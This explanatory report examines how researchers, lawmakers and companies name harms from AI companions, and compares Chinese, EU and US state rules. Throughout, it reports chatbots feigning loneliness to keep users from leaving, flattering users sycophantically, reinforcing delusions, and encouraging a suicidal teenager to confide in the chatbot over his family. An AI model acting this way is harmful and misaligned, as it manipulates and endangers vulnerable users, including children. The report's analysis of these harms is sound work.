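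Knox and colleagues identify this vulnerability as one of 18 potentially harmful traits of companions. They examine four of the traits in detail and suggest what might cause each one, such as training a chatbot to maximise engagement, and what harm might follow. They count a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be with no companion or a better-designed one. In Sony AI's *Studying the Risks and Benefits of AI Companions*, Knox says that people were discussing companions in terms borrowed from social media, such as privacy, addiction and misinformation. He thought some of those terms still applied, but that this approach "misses the relational dimension of companionship".

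The argument is that a simulated relationship can go wrong in ways that a feed cannot. A feed may hold a user's attention for hours, but a companion may also act jealous when she mentions her husband, and she may feel guilty about abandoning it. Another of the four traits is that companions have no natural endpoint. Human friendships often fade when somebody moves away or changes jobs, but a companion can remain available forever, so the user has to decide to end the relationship.

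Knox and colleagues give the example of a Replika user who worried on Reddit about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it. The user had then avoided it for about a day because facing it had become too uncomfortable. On an addiction questionnaire, this pause would probably count as a good sign, but the user was distressed because they felt responsible for software that seemed to need them.

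The evidence for the whole scheme is weaker than the evidence on goodbyes. Knox and colleagues say that most of their causal links are speculative, and they drew some of their examples from science fiction. The relational harms are not entirely new, though an AI companion can tell its user that it loves her, which a Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s, could not. Children grieved for their Tamagotchis, and Japanese owners held mourning ceremonies for their Sony robot dogs after the company stopped repairing them.

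### Support that nobody went looking for

People can end up with an AI companion without choosing one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support often begins by accident, in conversations with general-purpose chatbots. For instance, a worker might ask ChatGPT for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague who provoked it, and get a sympathetic answer. The next time she is upset, she may go to ChatGPT first. The researchers compare this to how colleagues become friends.

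They cite a survey in which about 25% of American users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports in which such conversations made up roughly 3% of the total. They also present a new result from the four-week ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants said at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| What the researchers asked people to discuss | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
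|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Anything they liked | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal topics | Little change | Little change |

The researchers asked for five minutes a day, which adds up to only two hours and 20 minutes over the trial, so the change did not require long use. Because they assigned topics at random, the difference between the groups is reasonable evidence that personal conversations caused the change. It is weaker evidence for the accidental part of the argument, because the researchers told the first group to have personal conversations. The group that could discuss anything is closer to ordinary use.

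The paper's title also goes further than this result. Someone who would rather tell ChatGPT about an argument with her mother is not necessarily dependent on it, and she may still phone her friends as often as before. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour. But if people did gradually stop confiding in each other, the loss could be serious, and no measure of addiction would detect it, because each person might use a chatbot for only a few minutes a day.

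The most serious case they describe is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family says he first used it for schoolwork, and they testified to the Senate that it came to present itself as knowing him better than anyone, even his brother. If their account is right, that bond depended on a long history, but part of the danger was that the chatbot encouraged a boy in despair to confide in it rather than in his family.

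### "AI psychosis"

Chatbots may also strengthen delusions. Sony AI cites a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with a chatbot he called his girlfriend, whose messages seemed to reinforce his plan. At his sentencing, the court heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it in December 2021. But he had previously applied for jobs that would have brought him close to the royal family, so the chatbot probably encouraged an idea he already had.

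One likely mechanism is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that the company said had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" (quoted in Knox and colleagues). Repetition probably matters more here than with a single sexual message, because a belief can grow firmer each time a chatbot agrees with it. Long use may therefore contribute to the harm, but only if the chatbot keeps agreeing. The same number of hours with a chatbot that questioned the belief could leave someone better off.

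Journalists, people on social media and some clinicians call such cases "AI psychosis". Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, helped spread the idea in August 2025 by writing that he had seen 12 people that year who were hospitalised after losing touch with reality because of AI. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, preferred the name "AI delusional disorder" because the reported cases involve mostly delusions, while psychosis can also include hallucinations and disordered thinking. The Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan warned that naming a condition too early can lead people to treat ordinary struggles as an illness.

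The name also implies that AI caused the illness, which is hard to establish. A man may talk to a chatbot all night because he is already becoming manic. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested more cautiously that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis.

"AI psychosis", like "addiction", can overstate or understate a problem. It overstates the problem when people apply it to anyone who loves a chatbot or overrates a business plan that ChatGPT praised. When people use the term strictly, it understates harm. A woman who spends her savings on that business plan may have been badly misled without being psychotic, so her family may decide there is nothing to worry about. The term could also lose its force if people start calling every AI enthusiast psychotic.

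Unlike "addiction", the label "AI psychosis" describes what a person has come to believe, so it directs attention to their conversations with the chatbot. It also names the product, which makes the chatbot's part in the harm harder to overlook, but people are then more likely to miss an illness that began before the chatbot was involved.

### Heavy use as a warning sign

Defenders of the term "addiction" can point out that both Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine had used chatbots for months before they died. If heavy use often comes before the worst outcomes, asking about it could save lives even when the hours themselves do not cause the harm.

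There are good reasons to expect a connection. Someone who talks to a chatbot constantly has more chances to receive a dangerous reply. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains one, whoever the user is. The chance of receiving at least one in *n* conversations is then:

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ*

This comes to about 0.1% for someone who has ten conversations and about 26% for someone who has 3,000. The real difference could be larger, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A lonely person who has come to trust a companion may also take its words more seriously.

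The cases that reach the courts can't show how strong the connection is, because reporters and lawyers are more likely to hear about a boy with months of chat logs than about someone who received one terrible answer and told nobody. Despair may also drive people to chatbots, as anxiety and depression seemed to do in the study of Chinese adolescents. In that case, heavy use would still be a warning sign, but reducing it might not remove the danger.

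Heavy use can be an accurate warning sign and still miss most of the people who come to harm. Suppose 1,000 people have 3,000 conversations each with a chatbot, and a million people have ten each. About 259 of the heavy users would receive a dangerous reply, compared with about 1,000 of the light users, who would make up roughly four-fifths of the total. A doctor would be right to worry most about the heavy users, but a company that protected only them would not prevent most of the dangerous replies. Different assumptions would change the proportions, and chatbot companies are best placed to find the real ones because they hold the conversation logs.

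## What words have lawmakers and AI companies chosen?

Lawmakers can regulate AI companions by naming the user's condition and requiring companies to step in when somebody becomes dependent. China mainly does this, though its rules also forbid some specific acts. Lawmakers can also name a type of design by its effect, such as encouraging excessive use, as the European Union mainly does. Or they can name an act, such as begging a child not to leave, as Washington State mainly does.

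The choice of words affects what a regulator has to prove. She needs to know a good deal about a user's life to show that the user is dependent, and she needs data on many users to show that a design encourages excessive use. The transcript alone may be enough to show that a chatbot begged someone to stay.

### China and the word *chenmi*

China's rules on "human-like interaction services" took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of speech to provide continuing emotional interaction. Five government bodies issued the rules, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

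English-language accounts of China's rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services describe their purpose differently. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported that the rules aimed to curb "emotional dependency". Caixin Global (2026), a business news service, mentioned concerns about addiction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists "anti-addiction measures".

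The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) sets out draft rules for human-like AI services. Three articles of the draft use *chenmi*, which means becoming too absorbed in something and is closer to "overindulgence" than "addiction". The Chinese name for the systems that limit children's time on video games uses the same word. The draft does not contain *chengyin*, a word doctors use for drug addiction. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates *chenmi* as "addiction" in one article and "addiction/overuse" in another.

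The final rules almost certainly kept *chenmi*. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, uses it to summarise the ban on inducing dependence. The full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), uses a word that means addiction, but that was the translator's choice. Chinese journalists do use *chengyin* when they write about Europe, as in the headline of Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a news report on the EU's plans to act against "addictive design". So readers who rely on English translations may think that China and the EU have adopted the same term when they have not.

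Because *chenmi* is not a diagnosis, a Chinese regulator can act without showing that anyone has a disorder. But neither version of the rules defines the word, so companies have to guess how much absorption counts as *chenmi*.

The main ban does require harm. In City-Yuwa's translation, a company must not pander to users so much that it makes them emotionally dependent or addicted and damages their real relationships. This resembles the clinical requirement of functional impairment, but it covers only impairment of relationships. It might not apply to a man who lost his job because of his roleplay with a chatbot but kept all his friends.

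Another article forbids companies from making it a service's goal to replace social contact, control users' minds, or induce addiction or dependence. A regulator would have to prove that the company intended this, which would be hard without internal documents like the ones that hurt Meta in New Mexico.

The Chinese government is regulating AI companions while also encouraging their development. According to Geopolitechs, Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, listed guarding against "addiction and dependency" as one of three aims of the draft rules. He also noted that national policy calls for faster development of companion AI. The final rules encourage companies to offer companionship to older people.

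### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The government published the draft on 27 December 2025 and the final text on 10 April 2026. In February, Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, warned that the draft could place significant new burdens on companies. Some of those burdens became lighter, but others became heavier:

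| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Those that imitate people and interact with users emotionally | Only those with continuing emotional interaction |
| Dependence | Assess how dependent users are and intervene against overindulgence | Be able to warn of excessive dependence, and show a pop-up on noticing it |
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to take a break | Remind the user to watch the time, and repeat this every two hours |
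| Children | A guardian must consent to emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives for under-18s; a guardian must consent to other services for under-14s |
| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and safety warnings, with no such ban |
| Suicide or self-harm | A member of staff takes over the conversation | The company intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
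| Leaving | Companion services must not stop users from leaving | No covered service may hinder leaving, for example by continuing the conversation |
| Fines in the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The draft would have required companies to assess how dependent each user was, which researchers still struggle to do even with questionnaires and willing participants. Companies would also have had to study intimate conversations closely, even though the draft required them to protect users' privacy. Under the final rules, companies are still expected to respond to dependence, but they are no longer explicitly required to assess it in this way.

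Meanwhile, the rules about specific acts and services became stricter. A company that must not sell a virtual boyfriend to a 16-year-old has to know her age, but it does not have to judge her state of mind. Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a commentary that supports the ban, complains that "minor modes" have often been a formality that teenagers could easily get around. The final rules require effective measures to identify minors.

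The government also removed a draft provision that could have hurt children by letting guardians demand that a company delete a minor's chat history. Geopolitechs describes a hypothetical 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years. One of her parents decides that she is "addicted to AI" and has the whole history deleted with an email. She would lose it because a parent used the word loosely, even if she had never had trouble stopping. The final rules give users the right to copy or delete their own conversations and no longer mention this power of guardians.

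The remedy for dependence is weak. A company that notices it mainly has to remind the user that the replies come from AI. 段 and colleagues expect that people who know this are much less likely to become emotionally dependent, but they cite no evidence. Many of the people who described their attachment to companions on Reddit knew they were talking to software. A reminder may help someone who is confused about what a chatbot is, but it may only irritate someone who is lonely.

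The reminder about time applies to anyone who uses a service continuously for more than two hours, according to City-Yuwa's translation of the full text. Latham & Watkins and the news site Sixth Tone describe it more narrowly, as something companies must send to users who seem addicted. Because the rule depends on time, companies don't have to judge a user's condition before sending the reminder, and a contented user can dismiss it.

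Caixin Global reports that the rules prompted Alibaba and ByteDance to disable persona features in their chatbots. This may have prevented some harm, but it may also have taken companions away from people who were fond of them, as Replika's maker did in 2023. The rules require companies, where they can, to give notice before ending a service, which gives people time to say goodbye but doesn't remove the loss.

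### Europe's "addictive design"

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, used the term "addictive design" in two proposals in the autumn of 2026, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text (the articles that create duties, as opposed to the introduction).

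The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, is a proposed consumer law. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which each country had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 EU countries. The explanatory memorandum says the directive predates the "attention economy", digital subscriptions and in-app purchases.

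Consumer law normally protects people when they decide whether to buy something. Someone scrolling through free videos isn't buying anything, so it is less obvious what decision a company has distorted. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that, under the proposal, continuing to use a service can count as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then apply when a company tricks someone into staying for another hour, even though she pays nothing.

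Article 17 deals with features that can encourage "compulsive" or "excessive" use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app many days in a row, and certain interactions with AI. Article 17 defines these features by their effect on use, while the "addictive feed" laws in California and New York define a feed by how a company selects the posts.

The proposed article would cover AI systems that simulate relationships, at least when the relationship encourages people to keep using them. Eastmoney's report, based on press accounts of a leaked draft, describes such systems as a major concern of the proposal. Users would have the right to turn the feature off. An ordinary assistant that answers a tax question and then stops would presumably not be covered, even if someone used it all night.

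An off switch for autoplay is easy to imagine, because the next video doesn't start. A switch for a simulated relationship is harder to design. It might stop a companion from pleading with users and messaging them when they are away. It might also stop the companion from being affectionate at all, which would remove the reason many people use it. If users can only choose between a clingy companion and a cold one, many will not use the switch.

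The proposal would also blacklist ten manipulative designs as unfair in all circumstances, so regulators would not have to prove harm in each case. Three could matter for companions: faking a notification that somebody has contacted the user, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and repeatedly asking users to change a decision they have already made. The Commission names acts in these parts of the proposal, much as Washington does.

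Companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue, according to Eastmoney. For a company with revenue of €1 billion, the maximum would be €60 million, about 2,000 times the largest fine in the Chinese rules. Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop offering a service, however. The European Parliament and the member states still have to consider the proposal, which would begin to apply 12 months after coming into force. The German government had already objected in October that the case for replacing the directive was not strong enough.

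### No diagnosis, and an off switch

ITIF (2026), the think tank that published Moschella's essay against the idea of technology addiction, rejects the whole category. Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, calls it "made-up". He argues that nobody can be diagnosed with social media addiction, as the EU's own research acknowledges, and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. He also thinks a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television.

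Grady is right that the name implies more than the science supports. But the definition requires only that a feature encourage excessive use, which it can do without making anybody an addict. Allcott and colleagues found evidence of excessive use when they let people set their own time limits. The Commission would need clinical evidence of addiction to diagnose users, but that evidence is much less important for deciding whether users should be able to turn off autoplay.

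His point about books is harder to answer, because "excessive" has no obvious threshold. A regulator could use the economists' test, which asks whether people would choose in advance to go without a feature. Many viewers would choose to go without autoplay, while few readers would ask a novelist to make the next chapter duller. The test gives a less clear answer for companions, because someone may want a chatbot that says it misses her when she is away and also wish it wouldn't say so at bedtime.

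Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects from the other side. She argues that the Commission has recognised the problem but left users to solve it. Companies' main duty is to provide the off switch. The Commission considered making companies turn these features off by default for everybody, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people got angry with the law instead of the companies.

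The default likely matters, because few people use the time limits already built into their phones. A switch three menus deep will probably help mainly people already determined to cut down.

The figure Domínguez de Olazábal cites is not a clear measure of public opinion. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. That group excludes people who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are seldom typical of the public.

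The proposal requires off switches for addictive features, and it also bans manipulative interfaces and unfair practices in general. She also warns that a company might argue its feature cannot be unfair because it provided a switch. If a court agreed, the article on addictive design could make it harder to act against manipulation. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that providing a switch is no defence.

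### Washington's list of acts

Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version the state's House passed, never uses the word "addiction". Its opening findings mention "emotional dependency", but companies have the same duties whether or not any user is dependent.

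If a company knows that a user is under 18, or aims its chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques". These are techniques that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The bill gives eight examples, paraphrased here:

- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or company
- praising the user excessively to create attachment or prolong use
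- imitating a romantic relationship
- feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete an account
- encouraging the user to withdraw from family and friends or to rely only on the chatbot for support
- encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the user needs to return often
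- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

A chatbot could do any of these on the first evening a child uses it, so the list covers several harms that a search for addicted users would miss. Megan Garcia alleged that a Character.AI character asked her son to stay faithful to it. This law would require a company to take reasonable measures against that message, however long the boy had used the app.

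Naming specific acts also avoids some scientific disputes. A lawyer can quote a chatbot telling a child to hide something from her mother, without needing a brain scan or a questionnaire. Each month, a regulator could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit of how companion apps respond when users say goodbye.

But a list of acts can be too broad, just as "addiction" can. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot that he has been thinking about suicide. It gives him the number of a crisis line, urges him to wake his father, and says he can come back and talk if he feels bad again. That offer might count as prompting him to return for emotional support, although many people would think it kind. A cautious company may program its chatbot to leave it out.

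A list can also be too narrow, because companies and chatbots may find tactics that nobody thought of. Washington's lawmakers reduced this problem with the word "including", which makes the eight items examples of a wider category but leaves some uncertainty about what else it contains. Several items also apply only to statements "designed" to have a certain effect, and a company may argue that it did not intend that effect. This argument would be weaker for the item on feigned distress, which does not contain the word "designed".

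Adults get much less protection. The bill requires a reminder every three hours that the companion is not human, and its measures against self-harm apply to everyone. But it still allows companions to beg adults, including lonely ones, to stay in the conversation.

### Oregon and California

Oregon passed a similar law, SB 1546, a week after Washington. California's SB 243 is older and has applied since the start of 2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets the three side by side:

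| | Washington | Oregon | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| When duties to minors begin | The company knows the user is a minor, or aims the chatbot at minors | The company knows or has reason to believe it | The company knows it |
| Rule against feigned distress when a minor leaves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule against unpredictable rewards | Not in the list | Yes | No |
| Reminder for minors that it is AI | Every hour | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
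| Sexual content | No explicit content or "suggestive dialogue" with minors | No explicit images, and no suggestion that a minor should have sex | No explicit images, and no direct statement that a minor should have sex |

Oregon's law comes closest to the research on gambling. Without calling users addicts, it requires companies to take reasonable measures against "variable rewards or affirmations" that reinforce behaviour or maximise engagement. A slot machine pays out unpredictably, and a companion could similarly be warm on some evenings and distant on others, so that a young user keeps coming back to see which it will be.

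Oregon's law also uses the term "emotional dependence," but unusually applies it to the chatbot. Companies must try to stop companions from simulating emotional dependence on the user. A chatbot that tells a child it can't cope without her breaks this rule even if she doesn't care about it. Washington's list refers to the child's dependence on the chatbot.

Oregon defines a companion more narrowly than Washington and California do. Under its law, a system has to remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that only answers what people ask might not be covered, even if a teenager confides in it every night. Washington and California define companions by what a chatbot is capable of. Gluck notes that their definitions may therefore cover tutors and general assistants not built for companionship.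 That makes these definitions better suited to the accidental companions that Shi and colleagues describe.

California's law requires reminders, a protocol for users who mention suicide, and a warning that companions may not suit some minors. It doesn't address how a chatbot tries to keep people talking. The reminders depend on time spent chatting, so a child who chats for 20 minutes a day will never see the one that suggests a break.

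People can sue under all three laws. In California and Oregon, an injured person can claim $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. Washington relies on its existing consumer protection act. Gluck expects that Oregon's limits on what a chatbot may say to minors could raise First Amendment problems. A company could more easily call a rule against feigned loneliness censorship than a rule about autoplay, because the loneliness rule restricts particular words. The state could reply that those words are a sales tactic aimed at children.

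### What the companies count

OpenAI uses the term "emotional reliance", which *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025) distinguishes from healthy engagement. Its example of a worrying pattern is someone who seems attached exclusively to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. This description is close to functional impairment and does not include craving or failed attempts to stop. A woman who talks to ChatGPT for only half an hour a day could qualify if she has given up on her friends.

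OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was roughly 1.2 million people. The estimate is more than a year old, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since.

This figure counts people whose messages suggested a strong attachment, some of whom may have been doing well, so it is not a rate of addiction or harm. It would also miss someone who had stopped seeing her friends but never mentioned it. The figure covers one week, so the share over a year could be higher if different people show these signs in different weeks. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can change the result a lot.

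OpenAI also tested its models' replies in conversations that involved emotional reliance. An updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the scores don't show how often either model failed in ordinary use. The test is closer to Washington's approach than the name "emotional reliance" suggests, because it measures what the chatbot does. But OpenAI wrote the standards and graded the replies with its own automated system, so a score from an outside tester would be more convincing.

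Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has used a more neutral term, "affective," which doesn't imply harm. Its *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) counted conversations as affective if people sought things like emotional support, company or relationship advice, so a single question about how to comfort a grieving friend would count. Affective conversations made up 2.9% of the total, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

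OpenAI counted users and messages that showed signs of attachment, while Anthropic counted conversations about certain subjects, so these figures cannot be used to tell whether people rely on ChatGPT more than on Claude. The figures also do not measure how often either chatbot tries to stop people from leaving, which an outsider would need to know to check whether a company was complying with Washington's law.

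"Emotional reliance" is more accurate than "addiction" here, since OpenAI was measuring attachment and not loss of control. But a company also has an interest in using the milder term, which sounds less alarming and is less likely to lead to lawsuits. The term also describes what the user does, so it can hide the company's part, as critics say "addiction" does.

### A 15-year-old tries to log off

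A 15-year-old girl spends about 20 minutes every evening on a companion app, talking to a chatbot that plays a friend she made up. One night she types that she has to go to sleep, and the chatbot replies that it gets so lonely without her and begs her to stay. She feels guilty and stays another half hour. She has never tried to cut down, her schoolwork is fine, and she is not addicted.

| Rule | Does it cover the plea? | What someone would have to show |
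|---|---|---|
| China: causing dependence | Probably not | The app made her dependent and damaged her real relationships |
| China: leaving | Yes | She asked to leave and the chatbot hindered her by carrying on |
| EU proposal: addictive design | Probably | The simulated relationship encourages compulsive or excessive use |
| Washington | Yes | The company knew her age or aimed the app at minors, and did not take reasonable measures |
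| Oregon | Yes | The company had reason to believe she was a minor, and did not take reasonable measures |
| California | No | – |

China's rules protect her because they bar any service from hindering a user's exit by continuing the conversation. This protection applies whatever her state of mind, and it does not come from the article about dependence. The app would have to stop when she asked. If the chatbot had played her boyfriend, the company could not have offered it to her at all.

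In Europe, much would depend on whether the feature was on when she opened the app. Eastmoney describes the off switch as something companies would have to offer adults, so her protection may depend on other provisions for minors and on how the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act fit together. If companies had to keep such features off for children, the chatbot would never plead with her. If they only had to offer a switch, she would have to find it, and might feel that using it was unkind to her friend. The blacklist might help if the chatbot pleaded several times, since it would be repeatedly asking her to change her decision, but a regulator would still have to decide whether a line of conversation counts as a design.

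The EU's AI Act already bans some manipulation of this kind. Geopolitechs explains that the ban covers systems that exploit age-related weaknesses to influence people's decisions in ways that cause harm. Losing half an hour of sleep is unlikely to be enough harm for the ban to apply.

Now suppose the chatbot says, "Before you go, there's something I've never told you," instead of pleading. Teasers like this kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Oregon's rule on goodbyes would probably not cover the message, because it expresses no distress and doesn't appeal to guilt or sympathy. Washington's might, if a court decided the company had designed the message to discourage breaks. China's rule on leaving covers it most easily, since the chatbot has carried on after she asked to stop.

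Her age matters too. If she had claimed to be 18 when she signed up, a company in Washington could say it didn't know she was a minor, unless it had aimed the app at minors. Oregon's standard is stricter because it covers companies that have reason to believe a user is under 18, and if she kept mentioning her ninth-grade homework, a company might have that reason. If she really were 18, neither state's rule on goodbyes would apply, but China's would.

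The results change again if the chatbot behaves well and the girl does not want to leave. She writes fantasy stories with it for six hours a night, it says goodnight whenever she asks, and she is failing at school. Washington's list of manipulative techniques may not apply. The company would still have to remind her every hour that she is talking to software, but she already knows that. In China, the company would have to send reminders about her time, show a pop-up if it noticed overindulgence, and offer a mode for minors with time limits. Europe's proposal could apply if something in the design encouraged her to carry on, but a regulator might struggle to identify anything other than her love of the story.

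Girls like her may not be rare. Escapist roleplay was the most common of the three types that Shen and colleagues found among people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots. A law that names only manipulative acts does little for people who can't stop using chatbots, and "addiction" may be the right word for some of them.

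## Which names would fit the evidence better?

A girl who can't stop writing stories with a chatbot needs different help from a girl whose chatbot sends messages begging her not to leave, so a single name is unlikely to suit both cases. The table compares "addiction" with six alternatives on five questions.

| Name | Person or product? | Does it admit degrees? | What mechanism does it name? | What must someone show? | Would an ordinary listener understand it? |
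|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Person | Yes, but people tend to picture the severe end | Loss of control | Lasting loss of control and serious harm | Yes, but often loosely |
| Problematic use | Person | Yes | None | That the use causes trouble, with no agreed threshold | Only roughly |
| Compulsive use | Person | Yes | Loss of control | Repeated failure to stop or cut down | Mostly |
| Emotional dependence | Person | Yes | Relying on a chatbot for comfort | That this harms the person or displaces other people | Yes, though it may sound like a weak character |
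| Addictive design | Product | Yes | Features that prolong use | That a feature makes people use the product too much | Yes, but they may assume the users are addicts |
| Manipulative technique | Product | Hardly, though one can count how often it happens | Guilt, pressure or deceit | What the chatbot said | Yes, with an example |
| A single harm, such as "lost sleep" or "encouraged self-harm" | Either | Usually | Sometimes | That it happened, and what caused it if the name blames a product | Yes |

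The last column is partly guesswork, because researchers have seldom asked the public what these terms mean to them.

### "Problematic" use

Many researchers prefer "problematic use". In May 2018 a European research network published a manifesto for the study of "problematic usage of the internet", with nine research priorities. *Are you on the internet or using screen-based devices?* (2025) argues for the term because "internet addiction" implies that people are addicted to a medium and leaves out problems too mild for a diagnosis. It calls the newer term useful for now, but suggests that researchers may later need to replace "internet" with "screens".

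Such a broad term has drawbacks. Mead and Sharpe (2020), in *Aligning the “Manifesto for a European Research Network”*, complain that the manifesto named problematic pornography use as a priority and then barely mentioned it again. Researchers also have not agreed on criteria, and *Impact of the COVID-19 lockdown on screen media use* reports estimates of problematic internet use ranging from 1% to 38%.

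Boston Children's Hospital uses a similar term, "problematic interactive media use". ConnectSafely's *Let’s Not Use “Addiction” to Describe Tech Use* (2023) recommends the hospital's guide and points out that only a medical professional can diagnose an addiction. That is a weak reason to avoid the word, because a parent can reasonably suspect a condition that only a medical professional can diagnose, such as asthma.

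A team from the hospital gives better reasons in *Placing problematic media use in context* (Carter, Powell and colleagues, 2025), a review of the charts of 205 patients aged 9 to 24 at its specialist clinic. One patient, EN, was a 13-year-old girl who stayed up late scrolling and watching shows. When her parents locked her phone in a safe, she tried to break the safe open. Her parents feared an addiction, though she saw no problem. A gaming diagnosis would not cover her, but the broader term lets doctors help her without waiting a year to see whether the pattern lasts.

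It also leaves the cause open, which seems right for these patients, since 79% had at least one diagnosed mental disorder and 62% had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. But they all came to the clinic before ChatGPT existed, so the study can't show how well the term works for AI companions.

Researchers can also change the name without changing what they measure. *Connected but at Risk*, a review of research on young people, uses the term "problematic social media use" when describing studies that relied on questionnaires such as the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale.

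Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, chose the term "problematic use" for generative AI to avoid assuming that anyone was addicted. They then based their questionnaire on the nine DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder, and estimated from a survey of people in China and the United States that 5% to 10% had problematic use. Their caution is sensible, but a journalist could easily report that figure as a rate of addiction.

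Vague terms can understate harm too. Sun and colleagues' comparison of terms defines problematic use as excessive but "non-disordered" behaviour, whereas *Abusive Practices, Self-regulation Strategies, and the Language of Addiction* says it is unclear whether problematic use and addiction are separate conditions or degrees of one. If a doctor tells a man who has lost his job that he has "problematic use", his family may conclude that he isn't ill. The American Academy of Pediatrics prefers the term partly because "addiction" blames the child, but "problematic use" also describes only what the user does and omits the product's part.

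### Compulsion, dependence and design

"Compulsive use" is more precise. *Connected but at Risk* uses the term only for loss of control, as measured by the Compulsive Internet Use Scale. The term fits someone who keeps deleting an app and reinstalling it, and it doesn't imply tolerance or withdrawal. However, it doesn't convey how much harm the person has suffered.

"Dependence" has caused trouble before. Sun and colleagues recount how, by a narrow vote, the revised third edition of the DSM adopted it instead of "addiction" for drug problems because of concerns about stigma. Clinicians objected that it confused compulsive drug-seeking with the body's adaptation to a drug. DSM-5 replaced the term with "substance use disorder", which is graded by severity.

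"Emotional dependence" could cause similar confusion, because people can become attached to a chatbot without depending on it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites a study in which people's attachment grew over five weeks of social and emotional AI use but their dependence did not. A relationship with a chatbot can also hurt people in other ways. Among the harms it identified, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, recorded negative emotions 37 times, dependency 19 times and anger 14 times.

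The term "addictive design" shifts attention to the product. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risk that their features cause addictive behaviour. Mbioh (2025), in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, argues that the law contradicts itself by treating users as if features had conditioned them like laboratory rats, yet relying on them to switch those features off.

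The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a man who can't resist autoplay at midnight may still be able to turn it off at breakfast. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people set limits on their future use when offered a tool for doing so.

Mbioh's more persuasive objection is that many people use social media compulsively because they are lonely, anxious or depressed, and that changing a feature leaves those problems in place. He proposes treating features as "risk multipliers". Suppose autoplay doubles everyone's risk of compulsive use. One person's risk might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and another's from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. The name "addictive design" suggests that the feature is equally dangerous to both.

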